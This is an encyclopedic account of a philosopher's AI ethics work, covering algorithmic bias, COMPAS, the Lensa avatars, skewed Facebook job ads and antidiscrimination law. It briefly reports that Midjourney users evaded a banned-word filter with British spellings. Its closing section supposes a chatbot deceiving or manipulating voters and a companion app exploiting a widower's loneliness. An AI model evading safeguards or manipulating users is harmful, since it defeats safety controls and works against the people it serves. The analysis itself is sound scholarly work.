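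Timing is also a problem, because trust takes years to build and the vote is next week. A false story can destroy trust even when hardly anyone believes it, because each side may assume the other does. The town therefore has to deal with the lie while trust is still low. When Edenberg's chapter went to press in 2020, Facebook had begun to prioritise COVID-19 information from the World Health Organization and the American health authorities, but it still let false political claims spread. A Rawlsian could support a similar policy for stories about invented deaths, because a platform that removes them does not judge anyone's religion or way of life.

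### Teaching and service in AI

In autumn 2024 Edenberg taught Computer Ethics, which Baruch lists under both philosophy and computer information systems. At Georgetown she had added ethics to other people's programming classes, but this was a full course on the subject. In 2025 she published a free set of classroom exercises on privacy, consent and algorithmic fairness, with reflection assignments and instructions for moderating discussion. Students use it to connect the theories they study with their own experience of technology. She made it for a CUNY teaching programme in which she has been a faculty fellow since May 2024.

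According to Baruch College, she has chaired a cross-college committee on AI curriculum development and served on another planning new AI degrees in the business school. She also helps run faculty working groups on responsible AI. In November 2023 she spoke on AI ethics at a CUNY Faculty Senate conference about how universities should govern themselves in the age of AI.

Edenberg organised a symposium called Ethical AIms for Baruch's Ethics Week with the legal scholar Yafit Lev-Aretz and Rhiannon Neilsen, who works on international security. *Addressing AI and Ethics*, a report in the student newspaper The Ticker, describes panels on higher education, social justice, the environment and creativity. The event also launched PELTA, an initiative on policy, ethics, law, technology and AI. Baruch College announced a podcast and a series of policy briefs for the initiative. A college news item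 about an AI symposium quotes Edenberg as saying that a minority-serving institution is well placed to discuss the effects of AI on "marginalized populations who can easily get overlooked".

She appeared in the 2021 edition of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", an annual list. The technology executive Mia Shah-Dand created it to recognise talented women in the field, according to Women in AI Ethics. Edenberg also won Baruch's Abraham J. Briloff Prize in Ethics that year. Her school at Baruch gave her awards for teaching in 2023, institutional leadership in 2024 and mentorship in 2025. In April 2025 she received CUNY's Henry Wasser Award, which recognises outstanding research by assistant professors in the humanities or science, according to Baruch College's *Baruch Professor Wins CUNY Award for Research Excellence* (2025).

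## Algorithmic bias and injustice: the work with Alexandra Wood and others, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 much of Edenberg's work on AI has been about algorithmic bias. People use the phrase both for any statistical deviation from a standard and for unjust treatment by an automated system, and her first paper on the subject is about the problems this double meaning causes. Baruch College lists five of her papers on algorithmic bias and injustice, three of them written with Alexandra Wood, a researcher at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Wood writes about law and computing, including the harms platforms cause by personalising what each user sees.

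Edenberg and Wood were both listed on the Brussels programme in 2017, but their first joint talk on bias seems to have been at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in Boston in 2022. The computer scientist Kobbi Nissim may have brought them together. He gave a talk on digital privacy with Edenberg in 2019, and she and Wood thank him in their first paper. Nissim also works on data cooperatives with Katrina Ligett, a co-author of Wood's. Through these cooperatives, people would manage their data jointly and deal with platforms as a group. In 2023 Edenberg, Wood, Nissim, Ligett and two others sent the European Commission comments on access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

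### Should "bias" be a neutral word?

In a hypothetical example, a court's software rates each defendant in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. The police later re-arrest 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, they re-arrest 60% of those rated high risk and 10% of those rated low risk, so a rating means the same thing for everybody. But for this to be true, the software has to rate 80 people in the first group as high risk and only 20 in the second. Among people whom the police never re-arrest, 32 of 50 in the first group (64%) were rated high risk, compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10%).

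In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) discuss COMPAS, a tool that many American courts used to predict re-arrest. Its predictions were almost as accurate for black men as for white men, but it wrongly rated many more black defendants as dangerous and many more white defendants as safe. COMPAS therefore passes if fairness means that scores predict equally well for everyone, but fails under "equalized odds", which requires equal error rates across groups. No tool can pass both tests when the groups' re-arrest rates differ, unless its predictions are perfect. By 2018, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had listed 21 definitions of fairness. Edenberg and Wood add that the re-arrest rates are partly a product of injustice, because police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily and stop black men more often.

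The philosophers David Danks and Alex London proposed in 2017 to use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard, whether statistical, moral or legal. Bias can come from the training data, what the algorithm takes into account, how it processes the data, its use in an unfamiliar setting, or how people interpret the output, and each source needs a different remedy. Some deviations are also useful. If an employer's records underrate women because past managers did, an engineer can make the software score women higher than the records warrant. This correction deliberately makes the estimates statistically biased in order to make hiring fairer, and a rule that required removing all bias would forbid it.

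Edenberg and Wood agree that engineers should say which deviation they mean by "bias", but they object to using the word as a neutral term. If bias is only deviation from a standard, every system has some, and a company can treat the demand for an unbiased algorithm as impossible to meet. People who protest about algorithmic bias usually mean racism, sexism or some other old prejudice, and they may be right about that even if they don't understand the statistics. Edenberg and Wood suggest more specific words, such as prejudice, discrimination and statistical weighting.

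The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In an engineering team, Danks and London's usage probably does little harm, because everyone there knows which standard is at issue. Edenberg and Wood have the better case about public debate, where people can easily end a conversation by saying "all algorithms are biased." They concede that replacing "bias" with "justice" would not be enough, because a company can also stall by asking which theory of justice its critics mean.

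### The Lensa avatars

Their main example of evasion dates from 2022, when Prisma Labs added "magic avatars" to its photo app Lensa. Users uploaded pictures of themselves, and the app retrained Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, on those pictures to produce portraits in various styles. One reporter, an Asian woman, found that the app portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts and warriors, while her own avatars were often topless or barely dressed. Other users complained that Lensa lightened their skin or slimmed their bodies.

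Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on more than five billion images and captions from the web, and a search for "Asian" in databases of this kind returned mostly pornography. Prisma Labs made adult images harder to produce and explained on its website that the model "reflects the biases humans incorporate into the images they produce". Edenberg and Wood call this deflection. Somebody chose to train an image generator on unfiltered web pages, and anyone who knew what those pages contained could have predicted the result. They add that technology companies like to take credit for shaping the future, but describe their products as mirrors of society when press coverage turns negative.

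The case is better evidence for the danger of blaming the data than for the danger of a neutral vocabulary, because Prisma Labs used "bias" in its ordinary moral sense. Responsibility is also more divided than the paper suggests. Prisma Labs used a model that others had trained, but it chose to sell portraits made with that model, apparently without checking carefully enough what it did to pictures of women.

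Blocking requests was an incomplete fix. When Midjourney, another image generator, banned various words for female anatomy in early 2023, users got around the ban with British spellings. Edenberg and Wood want developers to consult the people most likely to suffer before they release a product. They also suggest that companies should have to prove to a regulator that a system is safe and just, much as drug companies must prove that a medicine works. That would be harder for a general-purpose model because it has far more uses than a drug. Image generators have changed a great deal since 2022, so the Lensa reports don't show how often current ones produce such pictures.

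### Clear cases and contested theories

Edenberg and Wood worry that companies will use disagreement about justice as an excuse to wait. Drawing on Rawls, they answer that any acceptable theory of justice has to condemn racial discrimination and religious intolerance, and that public reason lets people justify rules by shared values of that kind without settling their other disagreements. A regulator can then act against software that turns down creditworthy black applicants, even if nobody has decided which of the 21 definitions is best.

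*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), an article in *Bioethics*, uses this principle to criticize most writing on algorithmic bias. Calling an algorithm biased often amounts to demanding that somebody repair it, compensate its victims or restrict its use. In public settings, such a demand needs a justification that reasonable people could accept. According to the article, the dominant accounts of bias lack one because they assume that an egalitarian theory of justice is correct and that any action that helps cause an unjust situation is itself wrong. Reasonable people disagree about both assumptions. The article develops a publicly justifiable account of bias to replace the dominant ones.

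This objection does not apply to the clearest cases. Someone who has no objection to unequal incomes can still condemn a lender who refuses applicants because they are black. Edenberg and Wood's complaint about Prisma Labs is that people made a choice with foreseeable results, not merely that the company was one cause among many. The objection is more serious for a lender whose neutral criteria happen to exclude more black applicants, and for the wider part of Edenberg and Wood's programme, in which they ask developers to correct inequalities and imbalances of power. Some reasonable citizens will think that this asks too much of the developers of a photo app, and a Rawlsian must give them an argument they could accept.

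### Who sees the job advertisement

In *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Edenberg and Wood start from a distinction between allocative and representational harm, which they credit to the AI scholar Kate Crawford and others. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from people because of their group, as when a woman gets a lower credit limit than her husband even though they share their finances. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts or labels a group in ways that reinforce its subordination, as when Google Photos labelled a user's black friends as gorillas in 2015. Most legal and technical definitions of fairness do not cover the Google Photos case because nobody lost a loan or a job.

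Edenberg and Wood argue that many representational harms are instances of epistemic injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a knower. If a committee discounts an expert's evidence because she is a woman, it commits what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women did before anyone coined the term "sexual harassment". The philosopher Kristie Dotson argued that sometimes the whole framework of accepted beliefs is at fault, so filling a gap in it will not help.

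Their longest example is advertising on Facebook. In 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that advertisers could exclude users from housing and job advertisements by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later agreed to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. But its software still selected the people in the advertiser's audience who were most likely to respond. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues found that advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% women. The audience for taxi-driving jobs was 75% black, and the audience for lumberjack jobs was over 90% men and 70% white.

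In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications explain who sees which job ads. They compared ads for similar jobs at different companies. With the same target audience, Facebook showed ads for software engineering jobs at Netflix to a larger share of women than ads for similar jobs at Nvidia. Qualifications do not explain that difference. Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and made up 19% of all employees at Nvidia, and the software seems to have learned who already worked at each company and shown the ads to similar people.

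A woman who never sees the lumberjack advertisement loses an opportunity, so the harm is allocative. Edenberg and Wood argue that it is also epistemic, because the software follows stereotypes about who does which work and helps to perpetuate them unnoticed. The employer may have asked for a balanced audience and never learned that he did not get one. The woman does not know what she has missed, so neither can object.

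The point about concealment is strong. It is less clear that the woman suffers epistemic injustice in Fricker's sense, since nobody disbelieves her and she has all the concepts she needs, missing only a fact. According to the paper, the skew also outlasted Facebook's reforms. One would expect this if the skew is rooted in deep systems of belief, but also if Facebook was simply optimising for clicks and men and women clicked on different things. Stereotypes may well explain the clicks, but the audience figures alone do not show that they do.

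The remedy for a skewed audience depends partly on what explains the skew. In January 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed with the US Justice Department to narrow the gap between the audience an advertiser chose for a housing advertisement and the audience that saw it. Meta had to keep the gap to 10% or less for 91.7% of these advertisements by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. Edenberg and Wood doubted that this would achieve much, because people who are unlikely to respond to an advertisement gain little from seeing it. They wanted Facebook to warn advertisers about likely skews and help them choose words and pictures that would draw a more varied response. The audience figures given earlier predate the agreement and do not describe Meta's current system.

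The paper's most useful idea may be its advice to decide, before choosing a measure of fairness, whether the aim is to describe the world or to improve it. In March 2022, 74 of the Fortune 500 companies had a woman as chief executive, about 15%. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly men is accurate, and a researcher counting executives needs that accuracy. A girl looking for a career might be better served by more varied pictures. Edenberg and Wood admit that a general search engine cannot distinguish between these users. Sometimes software can let users choose. Google Translate used to change "she is a doctor" to "he is a doctor" when the sentence was translated into a gender-neutral language and back, but it later began prompting users to choose between the two.

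Google ran into the opposite problem in February 2024, when users asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and got a racially diverse set. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Edenberg and Wood had written that fairer representation should show parts of the real world that prejudice has hidden, not fabricate an imaginary one. Gemini's pictures of soldiers don't meet that standard, unlike a picture of an actual woman who runs a company.

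Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) cites the paper and develops an account of epistemic injustice for systems whose output is convincing and seems authentic. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a formal measure of how far a system's results fall short of an ideal distribution of goods such as credibility. It describes this as a deliberate simplification. The measure will be useful only if researchers can first answer the moral question of how much credibility people ought to have.

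### The limits of civil rights law

The third paper with Wood, "Epistemic Injustice in Algorithmic Systems and the Limits of Civil Rights Law", came out in 2025, with Wood as first author. They presented it in Athens at the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. The 2023 papers had already described some of those limits. American antidiscrimination law applies mainly to regulated areas such as employment, housing, education and credit, and it looks for demonstrable harm. It doesn't cover a demeaning photo label, and it may not cover a job advertisement shown to a skewed audience if the employer's own criteria were neutral. But the Supreme Court expanded the law in 1986 when it recognised sexual harassment as employment discrimination, as Catharine MacKinnon had argued it should. Edenberg and Wood hoped that epistemic injustice could support a similar expansion.

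Federal policy has moved away from the doctrine of disparate impact. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that under this doctrine an apparently neutral system can be unlawful if it hurts people who share a protected characteristic and its user cannot justify it. The doctrine matters for software because a claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against it. The organisation's list of references, *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, cites a Justice Department rule of December 2025 that carried out the order by rescinding parts of the regulations on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

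An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private claims continue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software rejected people because of race, age and disability. According to *Old Law, New Bias*, a federal judge in California has let the age claim go ahead as a national action, which could include millions of people over 40.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove, though many legal scholars think they make it harder. A manager can always appeal to holistic judgement, and nobody can rerun his decision to see what drove it. An algorithm follows a specified procedure and gives reproducible results, so an investigator could submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the scores.

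They are right about any algorithm that investigators can access. Researchers could study Facebook because they could buy advertisements and see who received them, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot run an employer's software. Edenberg and Wood had warned in 2023 that claimants would need far more statistical evidence than they normally have. Access to data, which the Data Cooperatives group raised with the European Commission, may therefore matter as much as legal doctrine. But even perfectly measured unequal results would not win a case if the law considered only intent. Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law* describes a 2026 conference on how the law should handle discrimination that comes from data and models instead of people with intentions.

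### Harms, wrongs and institutions

Edenberg wrote "Algorithmic Harms, Algorithmic Wrongs, and Algorithmic Injustice" (2025) with Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher who works on the ethics of harm. The three things in the title do not always occur together. An employer whose software fairly rejects a weak applicant harms him by setting back his interests, but does not wrong him. An employer who rejects a strong applicant because of her religion wrongs her, even if she finds a better job the next day. Suppose that forty employers use the same program, which slightly underrates anyone who has taken time off to raise children. Each employer acts in good faith, yet many mothers cannot find work anywhere. That looks like an injustice, although it is hard to name anyone who committed a wrong.

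This distinction would help answer the complaint in *Bioethics* that critics of bias treat every contribution to an unjust situation as a wrong. One can call the pattern unjust and ask the government to change it without accusing any of the forty employers of wrongdoing.

Another 2025 article is called "Algorithmic Fairness, Meritocracy, and Institutional Justice". In a meritocracy the best-qualified applicant gets the job, but software that ranks applicants accurately will still favour those whose parents could afford good schools. Fairness may therefore require more than accurate ranking. Rawls applied principles of justice first to the main institutions of society, because they shape people's prospects from the start. Trump also put "meritocracy" in the title of his executive order, but he used the idea as a reason to abandon disparate-impact rules.

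In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) reaches a similar position from computer science. He once catalogued the definitions of fairness, but he now thinks the debate about whether algorithms can be fair is misguided, because an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. He wants researchers to examine the organisations and politics around a system. The risk is that a company will too readily agree that the problem is society, since a programmer cannot reform the schools. Prisma Labs said roughly this about its avatars. Critics of institutions therefore also need to explain what the company itself must do.

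The title of Edenberg's Paris talk, "AI Manipulation, Persuasion, and Deception", names three different things. On the usual definitions, a chatbot persuades a voter by giving her reasons she can weigh, deceives her by leading her to believe something false, and manipulates her by working on her fears or habits in a way that bypasses her judgement. Manipulation can be hard to detect because it may use only true statements. For example, a companion app might sell a widower a subscription by accurately mentioning how quiet his house has become.

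Some philosophers would say that software cannot manipulate or deceive anyone because it has no intentions. Edenberg and Wood had encountered the same problem in discrimination law. They warned that companies could avoid the question of who should be held responsible for the harm by keeping the discussion on whether AI has intentions.
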